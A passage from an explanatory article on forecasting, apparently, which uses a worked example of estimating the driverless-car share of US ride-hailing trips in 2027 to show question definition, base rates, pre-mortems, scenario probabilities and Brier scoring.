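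A time horizon measures what a model can do in a test on the day of its release, while the share of ride-hailing trips depends on factories, permits and customers, so these results don't mean that experts always underestimate software and overestimate cars. For a fair comparison, the institute would have to ask how many companies let agents work unsupervised for eight hours, and that number could grow much more slowly than the time horizon.

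### Making a forecast that someone can check

A city transport planner might want to know whether driverless cars will provide at least 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2027.

The Waymo question of 2018 shows why the planner should define what counts before estimating probabilities. A Level 4 car can still have an employee at the wheel, so if the planner cares about labour costs, the question should exclude cars with any staff on board. The planner should also specify whether free rides count, who will publish the total, and what happens if a company refuses to release its figures.

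The next step is to find the base rate, which is what has usually happened in similar cases. The share is now about 0.9%, and it has multiplied by an average of 1.8 each year since late 2024. Another year at that pace would bring it to about 1.6%. The range around that figure should be wide, because the share tripled and then barely grew. The history of company targets is another useful base rate. It suggests giving little weight to a plan for 20,000 cars until the factory is building them at the rate the plan requires.

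The planner can then consider separately whether the cars can drive themselves, whether regulators will allow it and whether companies can provide the service at scale. People who ask only about capability tend to forecast when a good demonstration will happen. The cars can already handle most city streets, so the answer depends on California's freeways, new city permits, the supply of cars and the number of customers. The chance that all of these go well is lower than the chance for any one of them.

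Finally, the planner should do what forecasters call a pre-mortem: imagine that it is 2028 and the forecast was badly wrong, and ask why. Mayland considered two possibilities. Growth might have been faster because regulators were permissive and Tesla turned cars already on the road into robotaxis with a software update. Or an accident might have led to a backlash and a year without growth, which would cut his forecast for 2030 from 17.3% to 8.6%.

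Putting rough chances on such stories turns them into a forecast. The chances in this table are only illustrative.

| What happens in 2027 | Chance | Share at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| A serious crash or wider bans stop growth | 20% | 0.9% |
| Growth continues at its two-year average | 45% | 1.6% |
| Waymo reaches about 10,000 cars and others add a little | 25% | 2.3% |
| Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and Tesla expands quickly | 10% | 6% |

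The middle outcome is 1.6%, and the chance of reaching 2.2% is 25% + 10%, or 35%. The average, about 2.1%, is higher than the middle outcome because the last row is so far above the others. A planner setting aside kerb space for robotaxis might use the middle outcome, but one worried about a sudden, large increase in cars should pay more attention to the last row.

When the figures come out, a 35% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.845 if the share reached 2.2% and 0.245 if it didn't. A single score is little evidence of the forecaster's skill, since events with a 35% chance happen about a third of the time. After 50 such questions, the planner can check whether events forecast at about 35% happened about that often, and whether the forecasts beat a simple extrapolation of the trend.
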